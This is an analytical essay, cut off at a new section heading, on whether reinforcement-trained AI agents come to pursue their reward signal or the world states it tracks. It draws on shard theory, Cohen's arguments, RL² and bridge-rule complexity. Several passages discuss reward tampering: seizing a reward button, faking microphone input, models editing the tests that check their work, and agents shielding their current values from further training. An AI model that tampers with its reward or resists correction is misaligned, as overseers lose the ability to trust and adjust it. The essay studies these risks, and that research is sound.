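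The trainers next set harder tasks, such as mazes and games of chess, all ending with a diamond. Training therefore strengthens the diamond shard on every task, while it strengthens maze skills only in mazes. As the AI becomes more sophisticated, it might develop stranger concepts that could replace "diamond". Turner argues that gradient starvation prevents this because decisions based on the diamond concept already earn the reward. Eventually the AI understands its own training and protects its interest in diamonds from further change.

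In Turner's story, the AI also develops a weak shard that favors a high number in its reward register, alongside others for power, games and human approval. He expects the reward shard to stay weak because it forms after the diamond shard, and because seeing a diamond activates the AI's diamond concept more strongly than reward activates its reward concept.

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected to the plan in *contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer*. He thinks training focused on diamonds would produce an unintelligent robot. To make it think, the trainers would have to set tasks whose rewards also encourage other internal goals, such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently. Any interest in diamonds would also be mixed with interests in glittering things, stones cut in certain ways and being close to diamonds. Once the AI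 could reflect on these goals and settle the conflicts between them, it might pursue something very different from making diamonds. Soares compares this to a person who loves mocking the other side but feels slightly uneasy about it. The love of mockery is stronger now, but the person might give it up after thinking it over.

Turner replied that the AI could have these interests as well as one in diamonds. He agreed that the diamond shard might not form properly and called this a primary way his story could go wrong, but he thought fairly simple measures would plausibly fix it.

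Soares's objection is a serious problem for anyone who wants an agent to pursue diamonds, but it gives little support to the signal hypothesis. An agent that pursued glittering things or stones cut in certain ways would still be pursuing features of the world. An agent could fail to pursue the state its designers want without pursuing its reward signal, and a choice between only μ_dist and μ_prox omits that possibility.

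### People, friends and dopamine

Turner and Pope based shard theory on people. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, gives the example of someone who sees a friend smile. The smile activates the person's reward center, and the brain then strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, like the decision to meet the friend or tell a joke. After this happens enough times, the person comes to value the friendship.

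People value their friends long before they learn that the brain has a reward system. Most people who learn about dopamine, a chemical involved in that system, don't organize their lives around getting more of it. Turner thinks people usually refuse to wirehead (stimulate their reward circuitry directly) because it would make them stop caring about the things they care about now, such as dogs.

Turner admits some of the comparison's limits. He thinks some people do care about reward for its own sake, and he expects that most people would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over pizza without the pleasure. He also says he doesn't know how pleasure relates to the brain's reward signal. So the human case suggests, at most, that reward ends up as one value among several.

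Cohen rejects the comparison for a different reason. He argues that people have many innate drives and so aren't pure reinforcement learners. Most people can remember feeling attracted to others before they had any romantic contact, so past rewards from such contact can't have taught them to want it. Cohen suspects that we also have instincts against cheating our own reward systems, which would explain why chewing food and spitting it out when we are full seems disgusting and pointless. If some of our goals come from evolution rather than from reward, it isn't surprising that we don't pursue reward at any cost, and we can infer little from our behavior about an agent that has only its reward to learn from.

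Defenders of shard theory answer that Cohen has misread it. The theory already includes hard-coded reward circuits in the brainstem and midbrain, and in it the brain learns by prediction as well as by reinforcement. The series *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety* similarly divides the brain into a part that learns from scratch, which includes the cortex and makes up more than 90% of the brain, and a much smaller part that steers that learning.

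This reply answers the charge that shard theory ignores innate structure. It could also account for Cohen's example, if the sight of an attractive person triggers a reward circuit before any contact. But it doesn't restore the comparison with AI. Evolution had a very long time to adjust many reward circuits to give people useful values, whereas Turner's robot has one button. Human social rewards also seem to depend on what a person is thinking. A friend's smile is less satisfying to someone who knows they got it by a trick, but the button works equally well however the robot gets someone to press it. *Self-Dialogue: Do Behaviorist Rewards Make Scheming AGIs?*, a debate between an imagined optimist and pessimist, considers a brain-like AI whose reward is "behaviorist", meaning roughly that it depends only on outward behavior. The pessimist expects such an AI to end up wanting reward itself,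 or wanting to force people to provide it.

### What pretraining changes

Turner has since withdrawn the order-of-learning argument for language models. In a later essay on TurnTrout, he explains that he had been picturing a robot that starts reinforcement learning knowing nothing about reward. A language model has by then been trained on a lot of human writing, including explanations of reinforcement learning and stories about AIs that want reward. It could have thoughts about reward from the first step, and reinforcement learning could strengthen them. He has added a similar correction to his answer about the blue wall. He had already warned in 2022 that he hadn't analyzed the effects of pretraining.

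The withdrawal also affects the diamond story, though Turner doesn't draw this conclusion. The AI in that story starts from a large pretrained network. If its training data included ordinary internet text, it would have a concept of reward before it approached its first diamond. Its diamond concept would then have no advantage from being available earlier, and the story would depend on the claim that seeing a diamond activates that concept more strongly than the concept of reward.

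That claim might still hold for language models in a modified form. A model can know about reward without thinking about it while solving a problem. To fix a bug, for example, it has to represent the code and the bug, but it doesn't have to think about reward. If one cue is present every time reward arrives and another is present only some of the time, the Rescorla-Wagner rule eventually assigns all the associative strength to the first. So if the model rarely thought about reward, its learned values would attach to features of the task.

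Turner's trainers put a diamond at the end of every task, but language models train on many kinds of problem with nothing so concrete in common, not even a single bug or line of code. He conceded in 2022 that training this broad might favor thoughts about reward, and Redwood Research makes a similar argument about goals that apply to every task. "Do the task" is also such a goal. One reply to the forum version of his later essay, *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, suggests that models like OpenAI's o3 already want something like this, at least when they write code. But these models can count tampering with the code that tests their work as solving the task, so the reply places this goal closer to reward than to what people intended.

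The original argument is still reasonable for agents that start from random weights, such as a network that learns a video game from its screen. The policy typically receives the game screen as input but not the reward, which only the training algorithm uses. It has to detect walls, enemies and coins to play at all, but nothing in the game requires it to represent the fact that it is being trained. If it later moved on to tasks that did require this, it would already have habits that earned reward, and training would do little to change them as long as the reward signal stayed accurate.

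## The view that reward reinforces and is not a hypothesis the agent holds

The choice between μ_dist and μ_prox arises only for an agent that tries to explain its reward, and Turner doubts that most trained networks do. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, he suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater", because reward changes the network that produced the behavior. This update can happen whether or not the network has beliefs about reward, and a network without such beliefs has no prior odds between the two hypotheses.

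### Reward as a multiplier

Turner's argument concerns policy-gradient methods, which train a network by making rewarded actions more likely. The simplest of them, REINFORCE, makes this change after each choice:

θ ← θ + α R ∇θ log πθ(a | s)

Here θ stands for the network's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its behavior. The agent observes s and takes action a, and πθ(a | s) is the probability the network gave that action. The gradient, ∇θ log πθ(a | s), is the direction of change in the weights that raises the logarithm of that probability fastest. R is the reward that followed, and the learning rate, α, keeps each change small. In a task with many steps, the algorithm adds up the gradients for all the actions and multiplies the sum by the total reward.

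The network computes its probabilities from s alone. The reward R is used only afterwards, to scale the weight update and, if R is negative, reverse its direction.

*Getting the hang of policy gradients by reframing optimization as RL* uses a stateless version of the problem, in which the agent picks an action without observing anything. Suppose the trash robot can pick up trash, do nothing, or press its own reward button. It has one weight for each action, and it turns the weights into probabilities by raising e to each weight and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Weights of 0, 0 and −4 give probabilities of 49.5%, 49.5% and 0.91%.

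The robot happens to pick up trash and gets a reward of 1. In a network this simple, the gradient is 1 − π for the action taken and −π for each of the others. With α = 0.5, the weight for picking up trash rises by 0.252, the weight for doing nothing falls by 0.248, and the weight for the button falls by 0.005. The new probabilities are 61.7%, 37.4% and 0.87%.

Pressing the button has become slightly less likely, even though it would have delivered the same reward. The update doesn't use any information about what the other actions would have earned. If the robot pressed the button on its next turn, the same calculation would roughly double the chance of another press, to 1.8%. But the robot starts out 55 times more likely to pick up trash than to press the button, so on average training pushes it 55 times harder toward picking up trash.

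### Three claims about reward

Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses options like "reward but no task completion" over ones like "task completion but no reward". In his example, such an agent prefers getting the reward from eating pizza, but no pizza, to getting the pizza but no reward. The definition is about choices, so an agent could meet it without representing reward anywhere in its network.

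Turner makes three independent claims about reward, one of which is that reward is not by definition an agent's goal. He quotes a standard textbook that describes reinforcement learning as learning "to maximize a numerical reward signal", and says he believed this while doing a PhD on the theory. Theorems do guarantee that some algorithms learn the policy that earns the most reward. Value iteration, for instance, keeps a table of each state's value and repeatedly passes value back from each state to the states that lead to it. If a very rewarding drug exists on the other side of the world, its value eventually reaches the agent's current state, and the agent sets off to get it. Turner points out that human learning doesn't force people to become addicts in this way. The theorems depend on conditions that don't hold in the real world, where an agent that tried every action at least once would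 soon destroy itself.

He also rejects the argument that training must produce reward optimizers because it selects for reward. If the agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects for reaching red objects as strongly as it selects for getting reward. Similarly, evolution selected for genetic fitness but produced people who mostly care about other things.

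In the Hear This Idea interview, Cohen answers the comparison with evolution by arguing that evolution is slow and can test a policy only by having someone live it out. It hasn't had time to adapt people to a world with sperm banks. A training algorithm with a model of the world could generate imagined cases like this and correct any policy that handled them badly. This is a fair point about algorithms with such a model, but REINFORCE as written above doesn't have one.

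Daniel Filan, another alignment researcher, defends the textbooks in the comments under Turner's essay. He reads them as saying that designers choose a reward function that gives high reward for good behavior, and the learning algorithm searches for a policy that gets as much reward as possible. Another comment proposes distinguishing the algorithm's target from the target of the policy it produces, and no longer speaking of the agent's target. With that distinction, Turner's point about definitions is hard to dispute.

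Turner next claims that reward functions don't represent goals. A utility function ranks outcomes by how good they are, while the training algorithm uses rewards to change the network. Giving the robot a reward of 1 for picking up trash and 0 for doing nothing expresses the same ranking as giving it 11 and 10. But with the larger rewards, a single update after picking up trash is 11 times as big, and doing nothing is also strongly reinforced. Over many small updates the extra 10 cancels out, so the average change follows the ranking, and it is reasonable to call reward the objective of the training process. Chris van Merwijk, who had co-written an earlier paper on trained systems that acquire their own objectives, made roughly this reply to Turner. He agreed that reward affects behavior only by reinforcing computations, and thought that whether to call it an objective was a question of terminology.

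The remaining claim is a prediction that trained systems will not primarily value their reward signal. Cohen could accept the other two claims and still reject this one. A comment on *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* distinguishes versions of the prediction by whether the supposed target is the original reward function or the number the AI receives, whether "maximizing" means explicitly aiming to maximize or only behaving that way, and whether the claim covers current AI or systems of any scale. The commenter interprets Turner as mainly saying that an AI will not act as though it were maximizing the number it receives, however far developers scale it up. The essay itself defends the weaker claim that executing a policy trained with current methods doesn't necessarily produce a system that maximizes the reward function. Cohen's argument is compatible with that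 claim because it concerns much more advanced agents. The essay adds that the researchers who design these algorithms do want to maximize reward and keep replacing methods that fall short.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, objected that limited exploration would plausibly teach an agent to value the task instead of the reward only if the two matched perfectly in practice, which he called an extremely strong condition. Steve Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, replied that the first few examples could leave an agent wanting to complete the task, wanting the reward, or both. He said that an agent that wanted to complete the task and later came to understand its situation might deliberately avoid experiences that would change what it wants. He added that training doesn't always select a policy that earns slightly more reward, since other features of the algorithm, such as regularization,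 can favor a different one.

### Cohen's video-game argument

Cohen's main reply is about agents that have to learn what to do as they act. In the interview, he imagines an agent that keeps facing video games it has never seen. In one version, it plays each game 50 times. Nobody tells it the goal, so it has to use its first attempts to find out what counts as success. To do that, it must treat some of its observations, most obviously the score, as information about what it should be trying to accomplish.

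Cohen suggests describing this agent without the word "reward". It sees the score, takes it as evidence of success, experiments to find out what raises it, and then does those things. He thinks this is the same as believing that the score is reward and trying to maximize reward. Critics have objected that such an agent could do as people do, starting with a guess about what counts as success and revising it for the game at hand. He answers that revising such a guess in light of the score is the process he means, so the agent holds hypotheses about reward even if no one calls them that.

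Such an agent could tamper with its evidence, because it has to keep learning about its goal as it acts and it gets that information through a physical channel. Cohen gives the example of a chatbot that has learned to treat remarks like "perfect, that's great" as the sign of success. A very capable version could tamper with what its microphone picks up so that it receives those remarks.

He also doubts that a system could get far more reward than any person could without trying to, and he thinks it would take tremendous evidence to set this consideration aside. The argument is strongest for unfamiliar tasks, because on a familiar one, earlier training can have built in whatever works, as with the chess program.

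However, Cohen and Turner use "reward" differently. Turner means the R that multiplies the gradient, and a policy may never see R. Cohen means any observation that the agent treats as evidence about its goal. A score on the screen usually agrees with the R in the training algorithm, but an agent could pursue the score without knowing anything about R.

### When reward is also an input

Some training methods supply the network with both. In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) trained a network to do its own reinforcement learning, an approach known as meta-reinforcement learning. At each step the network receives the current state, its last action, the reward that followed and a flag that marks the end of an episode. The network is recurrent, meaning that it carries internal activations, called its hidden state, from one step to the next.

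In each training trial, the network attempts a new, randomly drawn task for several episodes. Its hidden state carries over between episodes and resets when the task changes. An ordinary policy-gradient algorithm slowly adjusts the weights to increase the total reward for the whole trial. The network can earn a high total only if it uses the early episodes to identify the task and then acts on that information. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this an implicit need to explore, since the objective includes no term for exploration. After training, the network can adapt to a new task with its weights fixed, because its activations change with every reward.

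Duan and colleagues tested this on bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among several "arms", each of which gives a reward of 1 with its own unknown probability. Suppose an arm has given a reward on two of three pulls. If every reward probability was equally likely beforehand, the best estimate of this arm's probability is (2 + 1)/(3 + 2), or 0.6. A network that does well has to keep something equivalent to these counts in its hidden state. With 10 arms and 100 pulls, the trained network averaged a total reward of 83.5, compared with 49.9 for random choice and 82.8 for an approximation to the Gittins index, a method based on the Bayesian solution. On the hardest problems, with 50 arms and 500 pulls, the network averaged 438.9 and the Gittins method 463.7. The same network matched the Gittins method when trained to imitate its choices, so the weakness seems to come from the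 slow outer training rather than from what the network can represent.

These results support Cohen on an important point, because they show that a policy-gradient algorithm that holds no hypotheses can produce a network that does something close to Bayesian inference about reward. *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016) emphasizes that the learned procedure can differ starkly from the algorithm that trained it, with its own learning rate and way of exploring. So the trained network may have a reward model even if the training algorithm has none.

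But the bandit network's hypotheses are about which arm gives the most reward, not about whether reward depends on the state of the world or on the signal the agent receives. Duan and colleagues describe the distribution of training tasks as the prior they want to instill in the agent. If none of those tasks includes a way to get the reward signal without doing the task, nothing in training would teach the network to consider that possibility. Cohen's argument requires the agent to test kinds of hypotheses beyond those that were useful in training. That seems more likely for an agent with broad experience than for one trained only on bandit problems.

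Using reward as an input also creates two copies of it. In *Learning to reinforcement learn*, one copy goes to the network and the other to the procedure that tunes its weights. If an agent learns to forge only the copy it sees, the trainer's copy stays low, so training gradually discourages the forgery and can teach the agent to distrust a faked input. If the agent instead alters the reward before it is copied, both copies rise and training reinforces the tampering.

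### Chasing the score only where the task requires it

An agent that can pursue a score might do so only when the task gives it no other information about what to do. *RL²* includes experiments with and without such information. The arms of a bandit look alike, so past rewards are the only evidence about which to choose. In another experiment, the network had to find a red block in a maze, and the block stayed in the same place for every episode of a trial. The network received a reward of +1 for reaching the block and lost 0.04 for each step. A network could solve these mazes by remembering where it saw the block, without using the reward input.

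Cohen doubts that the strategy would stay confined in this way. He expects that once an agent finds it can master new settings quickly by working out the source of reward, it will consider the same strategy elsewhere and find that it works there too. But the strategy has an advantage only on unfamiliar or badly scored tasks, so Cohen's prediction depends on how many of an agent's tasks are like that.

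In the comments under Turner's essay, Wei Dai, a longtime writer on decision theory and AI, described in more detail how the strategy might spread. Suppose the network receives reward as an input and has developed curiosity. It notices that the reward depends on its own behavior and considers trying to raise it, but at first decides against this. Training might then find a small change to the network that would increase its reward by making it decide to try.

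Quintin Pope, Turner's collaborator on shard theory, replied that if the agent never tries seeking reward, there is no gradient toward it. Matthew Gray disagreed. He argued that the inclination to seek reward is part of the network's internal computation, which training adjusts along with the final action.

The gradient in the REINFORCE formula covers every weight that affects the probability of the action taken. Gray is therefore right that an inclination toward reward can grow without ever having decided an action by itself, as long as it made some rewarded action a little more likely. But an inclination to finish the task grows in the same way, and the formula doesn't favor either one when both make the same action more likely. Pope is also right that an unexecuted plan to tamper isn't reinforced by the reward it would have earned. Turner replied to Gray that habits learned earlier would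 leave little for the new inclination to improve.

### "It believes" and "it wants"

Cohen thinks much of the disagreement is about wording. In his view, saying that an agent believes reward comes from winning at chess means the same as saying that it just wants to win at chess. He prefers the first, which he uses, because it makes clear that the agent must have an enormous inductive bias toward one explanation of its reward.

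The translation works for an agent that remains completely certain about what its reward is. If it is sure that reward equals the number on the magic box, it ranks actions by their effect on that number, as an agent that wanted a high number would. It would treat a reward that contradicted this belief as a fluke. The translation also works for a policy that has fixed weights and doesn't receive reward as an input, because it can't get any evidence about reward. Cohen says in the interview that agents that stop seeing reward after training will be of limited use in some contexts, so he expects many advanced agents to keep seeing it.

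Even here, his wording tilts the argument somewhat. The phrase "enormous inductive bias" makes the ordinary condition of a network that has never represented its reward sound like an unusual defect that a designer would have to produce on purpose. Such a network doesn't reject the signal hypothesis, because it forms no hypotheses about its reward.

The two descriptions imply different behavior once the agent is uncertain about what determines its reward. The agent in the earlier example earns 0.6 per step by honest work and can hold up a card that reads "1". Suppose it gives the signal hypothesis a probability of 0.1 and has 100 steps left. Holding up the card for one step lowers its expected reward on that step by 0.05 but offers an expected gain of almost 4 over the other 99, so it runs the test. An agent that simply wants the number on the box to be high would lower that number by 0.1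 by holding up the card and gain nothing. It might see the camera misread the box, learn that its reward follows the camera, and carry on working. The same observation would give the first agent a reason to switch from working to holding up the card.

An agent may also refuse a test that it knows would earn reward, as Turner's trash robot does when it leaves its button alone. In another example, which Turner approved in the comments, an agent's reward depends on human approval. Training first strengthens its honest behavior. Later the agent realizes that tricking people would also earn reward, and that doing so would make it more inclined to trick them, so it avoids trying. Filan doubts this because training in a complicated environment should also strengthen a tendency to try new things in case they turn out well, and he expects that tendency to lead toward manipulation. Turner thinks the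 tendency would become more selective with experience, and says that he himself is curious about math and art but not about a life of crime.

Some of the behavior that people fear could come from an AI that wants reward or from one that wants something else. Pope remarks that an AI that cared only about cleaning up trash would probably still want control of its reward button, to prevent anyone from using it to change what the AI values. After seizing the button, an AI that wanted reward would keep it pressed, while one that wanted clean rooms would have no use for the reward and would go back to cleaning. An observer who saw only the seizure couldn't tell which kind of AI it was.

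### Planners with an explicit reward model

In a note added to his essay in 2023, Turner says it addresses model-free policy-gradient methods, such as REINFORCE and the widely used PPO. He agrees that AIXI would pursue its reward signal whatever the consequences, and he lists AIXI and other hard-coded planning agents as known exceptions to his argument. He denies that real systems become more like AIXI as training improves. Cohen's argument applies directly to such planners because they hold explicit hypotheses about reward.

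Charlie Steiner, another commenter, proposed an experiment to compare the different kinds of agent. An agent in a grid world has a simple task near its starting point. In a distant part of the grid, an automatic system sets a pattern of buttons, and the pattern at the end of the episode determines the reward. The system sets the pattern according to the agent's success 99% of the time and at random otherwise. The agent can walk over and change the buttons itself, but the rule that links patterns to rewards is hard to guess.

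If a wrong pattern usually brought a very bad reward, Steiner expected an ordinary policy learner to master the task and never learn to manipulate the buttons. If a wrong pattern did little harm, he expected a sizable fraction of such agents to start interfering with the buttons. He expected a sizable fraction of model-based agents to learn to set the buttons even when mistakes were heavily penalized. He thought an agent built to explore difficult environments, such as the game-playing system Agent57, would be even better at this.

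Turner said that these sounded somewhat like predictions he would make, and repeated his point about keeping the button out of reach early in training. Steiner replied that Agent57 or a successor would press the button as soon as it worked out how. In his view, the design changes that let an agent succeed at games with very rare rewards are much the same as those that make it act as if motivated by reward.

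## What it costs to locate the signal inside a world model

Cohen treats the signal hypothesis as a small addition to a world model that the agent needs anyway, but the agent still has to pick out one camera or memory cell from everything in that model. How much this added complexity matters depends partly on whether the agent includes itself in its world model.

### Agents outside and inside the world

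In *Embedded Agency*, Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant illustrate the difference with two characters. Alexei plays a video game by watching the screen and pressing buttons, and he never has to think about himself because he isn't in the game. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to affect and is made of the same material as everything else in it. Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei "dualistic", and AIXI is one of them.

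Each of AIXI's hypotheses is a program, q, that takes the agent's actions and outputs its observations and rewards in order:

U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ

U is the computer that runs the program, and a, o and r are the actions, observations and rewards. *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015) explains that the reward in this setup is one part of what the agent observes. The environment can affect the agent only through its senses. AIXI is designed to seek a high total of r, so it never has to work out which number is its reward.

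AIXI is given its goal, but it still has to predict r. A program that predicts the inputs of a machine in a physical world would probably simulate that world and then specify where in the simulation to read off the next observation and reward. AIXI therefore has to locate the machine to predict what will happen to it.

If Emmy models herself as one machine among many, the signal hypothesis has to specify which computer and which memory cell carry her reward.

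A capable agent may need to locate its own computer for other reasons. In Soares's "Heating Up game", a box contains ten prizes and lets each agent take one. An agent could take all ten by cracking the box open, but cracking it requires a very large computation, and the box destroys its prizes if a thermometer detects too much heat from the agent. To choose well, the agent has to know that its computation heats a physical object near the thermometer.

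### Bridge rules

A world model describes things like atoms or tables, while an agent's inputs come in some other format, such as pixel values. A bridge rule connects the two. Bensinger (2013), in *Building Phenomenological Bridges*, explains this with an imaginary agent, Cai, which sees a sequence of cyan, yellow and magenta patches. Cai believes that it is the black tile at the center of a 3×3 grid of white, black and gray tiles, and that the colors come from the four tiles touching it.

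Bensinger gives two hypotheses that fit everything Cai has seen. In the first, black tiles always look cyan, white tiles yellow and gray tiles magenta. This simple bridge requires complicated physics, with several exceptions to the laws that govern how tiles change. In the second, the only law is that neighboring gray and white tiles swap shades, but the bridge is more complicated, because a gray tile to the north looks as if it were black. The two hypotheses predict different future colors.

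Bensinger uses the term "bridge hypothesis" for a bridge rule that an agent treats as a belief it can revise. He warns against penalizing the complexity of these hypotheses too little or too much. An agent that could use complicated bridges without penalty might decide that the universe is a single apricot, with a separate bridge from each atom to some complex experience. An agent that insisted on very simple bridges might decide that the world consists of objects shaped like its own mental states.

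The two explanations of reward are also bridge hypotheses, since each connects some part of the modeled world to a number the agent receives. The signal hypothesis starts its bridge at a memory cell, while the world-state hypothesis starts at the magic box. Suppose the camera sometimes misreads a 7 as a 1. The world-state hypothesis then needs an exception in its bridge, like the one for gray tiles to the north. The signal hypothesis can keep a simple bridge, but its world model has to include the camera's fault to predict the memory cell's contents.

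Naturalized induction, the problem of learning a world model that includes the learner, has no accepted solution. Soares lists three open questions: which possible worlds the agent should consider, how to score its predictions when the world can change the agent, and which worlds should count as simple. Without an answer to the third, researchers have no agreed way to measure how much complexity is added by locating the signal inside a world model.

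Soares also shows why an agent can't just simulate every world of reasonable size. Suppose it considers only worlds that take at most t computing steps per turn. Running all those simulations takes the agent more than t steps, so any world that contains the agent also takes more than t steps. The agent therefore gives its own existence a probability of zero. To consider the signal hypothesis, a real agent would need a rough model of its computer that included the memory cell and left out most of the processor's work.

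### Thirty bits for one item in a billion

The number of bits needed to locate the signal is easy to calculate if the agent has a plain list of candidates. Each bit cuts the list in half, so picking one item out of N takes log₂ N bits, or about 30 bits for a billion candidates. Under the description-length prior, adding these bits has the same effect as dividing a fixed weight equally among the candidates.

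To locate its reward signal, an agent might have to pick one computer out of a billion and then one byte out of 64 gigabytes of memory. The first choice takes 30 bits and the second takes 36. If the world-state hypothesis didn't need these 66 bits, the difference would favor it by about 7 × 10^19 to 1.

But the world-state hypothesis often needs extra bits to specify a particular object too. The magic box is one object among a great many, and picking out one person from eight billion takes 33 bits. These bits aren't needed if the designers care about a kind of thing instead of a particular one. "The amount of diamond in the world" requires a concept of diamond but no location. The AI in Turner's diamond story could therefore define its goal without locating anything, whereas a goal about its reward register would have to specify which register.

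These figures assume that nothing distinguishes the items from one another. An unusual item may have a much shorter description, such as "the largest computer in the building".

Finding the item that carries the signal doesn't make up for its low prior probability. Suppose an agent gives a probability of one half to the hypothesis that reward equals the number on the box, which can be 0 or 1. It divides the other half equally among a billion hypotheses, each of which equates reward with the value of a different memory cell. Each wrong cell matches any given reward half the time by chance, so after 60 rewards the correct cell is almost certainly the only one left. The agent has then identified the cell that carries the signal, but it still considers the box hypothesis a billion times more likely, because the number on the box has also matched every reward.

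This calculation assumes that only one cell matches the rewards. If a thousand cells always held the same number, all thousand hypotheses would fit the rewards, and together they would have a thousand times the weight of one. The signal hypothesis as a whole would then need about ten fewer bits to specify a location.

### Observers weighted by description length

A proposal called UDASSA applies the same arithmetic to the question of which observer you should expect to be. The name combines "universal distribution", the coin-flip prior over programs, with "absolute self-selection assumption". Under that assumption, you should treat your present moment of experience as a random draw from all such moments. Finney's *Summary of UDASSA* credits the underlying ideas to Wei Dai and others, though Dai has since rejected the proposal.

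The weight of a moment of experience depends on the programs that output it. Finney strongly suspects that the largest contribution comes from programs with two parts, one that generates a universe and one that selects the observer within it. The weight is then roughly

2^−(K(universe) + K(location))

For two observers in the same universe, the first term cancels. If locating one takes 100 bits and locating the other takes 110, the first has about a thousand times the weight. Finney adds that exact copies count separately, so an observer with more copies has more weight.

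The same reasoning can be applied to an agent's inputs, although UDASSA isn't a theory of reward. A two-part program for those inputs would simulate the world, then find the agent's computer and read what arrives there. On the signal hypothesis, the reward is one more number to read in the same place. On the world-state hypothesis, the program also has to find the box in the simulation. The signal hypothesis could therefore be the shorter one, because the program has to locate the computer in either case.

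### Infra-Bayesian physicalism

In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel give the complexity of bridge rules as one reason to abandon them. A bridge rule may have to translate a quantum wavefunction into pixel values and the agent's actions back into physical signals. They think such a rule probably takes more bits to describe than the laws of physics. They add that an agent that starts out with bridge rules finds it about as plausible that it is a random clump of dust as that it is a robot, because the bridge rules for the two are about equally hard to specify.

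One reply is that the agent will soon learn where the signal is. *Embedded Agency* shows that a Bayesian learner loses at most 30 bits in total relative to a hypothesis with prior weight 2^(−30). Kosoy and Appel answer that practical learners can need far more data than this bound suggests. Their example is a game that rewards an agent only for entering a complete password correctly. A nine-digit password has a billion possibilities, so it takes 30 bits to specify, but an agent guessing one at a time needs about half a billion attempts on average. An agent that can compare its memory contents with its past rewards will find the reward cell quickly, but one that can only change one cell at a time and see what happens is in much the same position as the password guesser.

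Kosoy and Appel also describe a bias that favors short descriptions of the agent's own inputs. If someone throws a towel over the camera, every pixel turns black. This is easy to describe in pixels, so a hypothesis that the world then starts behaving differently is only slightly longer than one in which nothing special happens. An agent like AIXI would therefore be quite uncertain about what a towel might do, even though covering a camera is physically unremarkable. The same bias should help the signal hypothesis, because an agent that describes the world in terms of its inputs has a very short description of its reward.

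In their alternative, a hypothesis describes both physical states and the results of computations. A mathematical operation called the bridge transform determines which programs the universe runs. The agent has access to its own source code and finds itself wherever the universe runs that code, so its hypotheses don't need a separate bridge rule to locate it.

The agent's values also depend on computations. For a "selfish" agent, which cares only about its own observations, the relevant computation is its own source code, while for an agent that wants diamonds, it is a simulation of the physics that defines diamonds. Kosoy and Appel considered using a map from physical states to valued things instead, but rejected this because the map is "essentially a bridge rule" and has the same problems. An ordinary agent that holds the world-state hypothesis needs such a map, so it can't avoid the added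 complexity of a bridge rule just by ignoring its own hardware.

Infra-Bayesian physicalism doesn't determine which explanation of reward a learner will favor, because the designers choose in advance what the agent values. It also implies that, for a selfish agent, death must be the worst possible outcome and making more copies of itself must always be beneficial. Kosoy and Appel find this odd and suggest several responses, including that something may be wrong with the theory.

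### When both hypotheses share the bridge

The location cost counts against the signal hypothesis only if the world-state hypothesis can avoid it. An agent that predicts its own observations needs a bridge rule under either hypothesis:

K(signal) ≈ K(W) + B + s

K(world state) ≈ K(W) + B + p

Both hypotheses include the world model W and a bridge rule of length B for the agent's observations. The signal hypothesis needs s extra bits to specify which input is the reward. The world-state hypothesis needs p extra bits to point to the box, or to whatever else the designers care about. Suppose B is 66 bits, reward arrives on one of 32 input lines, and the box is one of a billion objects. Then s is 5 and p is 30. The 66 bits cancel, so the signal hypothesis starts out favored by 25 bits, or about 34 million to 1.

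The bridge can also shorten the description needed to locate the box. If the box is always in front of the camera, "the box in the middle of the picture" might take only 8 bits, which reduces the signal hypothesis's lead to 8 to 1. With human satisfaction, the bridge can help the agent find the person through their keyboard, but it doesn't supply the concept of satisfaction. *Embedded Agency* describes a related problem. An agent that is supposed to learn what humans want has to identify humans reliably, and object recognition that is only decent on average could lead back to wireheading.

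A weakness of the sharing argument is that a bridge rule can predict observations without including any hardware. Cai, for example, represents itself as a single black tile, and its bridge rule goes straight from the neighboring tiles to colors, without modeling an eye or a circuit. A robot could similarly predict its camera images from a viewpoint in a three-dimensional scene. Specifying the viewpoint's three coordinates and three angles, each to one part in a thousand, takes about 60 bits. The robot's model would then contain no camera, so it couldn't reuse the bridge rule to state the signal hypothesis.

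Bensinger expects that Cai will eventually need bridge hypotheses about its own hardware to predict its own behavior reliably. A towel over the camera would also give the robot a reason to form such hypotheses, since a model with only a viewpoint doesn't explain why the picture went black while the room stayed the same.

The argument also assumes that reward arrives with the agent's other inputs. This is true of AIXI but not of many policy learners, whose reward may come from a program on a different computer. A bridge rule for the agent's observations doesn't locate that computer, so in the example above, s could rise from 5 bits to 66, which would favor the world-state hypothesis by 36 bits.

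The costs for three kinds of agent compare as follows, with each entry marked as a source's claim or an inference:

| Agent | Bridge rule for its inputs | Extra cost of the signal hypothesis | Extra cost of the world-state hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside its world, with reward as an input | Needed to model a physical world (source: Kosoy and Appel) | Almost none, because reward is already a separate part of each observation (inference from Soares's account) | A pointer to the box or to human satisfaction (inference) |
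| Embedded in its world and predicting its inputs | Needed (source: Bensinger) and shared by both hypotheses (inference) | A few bits if the bridge includes the hardware that carries reward, and up to the full location cost otherwise (inference) | A pointer, which is shorter for things near the agent's sensors; for a kind of thing, only a concept (inference) |
| A network that never models its own hardware | None that includes hardware (inference) | A concept of the hardware as well as its location (inference) | Possibly very little, if the task already requires the network to represent the relevant state (inference) |

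All these comparisons give bits in the bridge rule the same weight as bits in the physics. Bensinger's *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?* warns that an agent that separates bridge hypotheses from physical ones might penalize one kind too heavily relative to the other. If bits in a bridge rule counted double, the 25-bit lead in the example would become 50 bits.

The network in the last row may not need to know where its reward is stored to pursue it. For a language model trained on text about reinforcement learning, "my reward" is a short description even if the model can't identify which computer holds the number. The model would need to find that computer only to tamper with it. The difficulty of locating the signal would then hinder tampering but do little to stop the model from pursuing the reward.

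## Which kind of simplicity neural network training prefers

A difference of 36 or 66 bits is decisive for a learner that weights hypotheses by description length. That difference helps predict what a neural network learns only if training tends to find functions with short descriptions. Several other kinds of simplicity might be better predictors.

### Random weights and short descriptions

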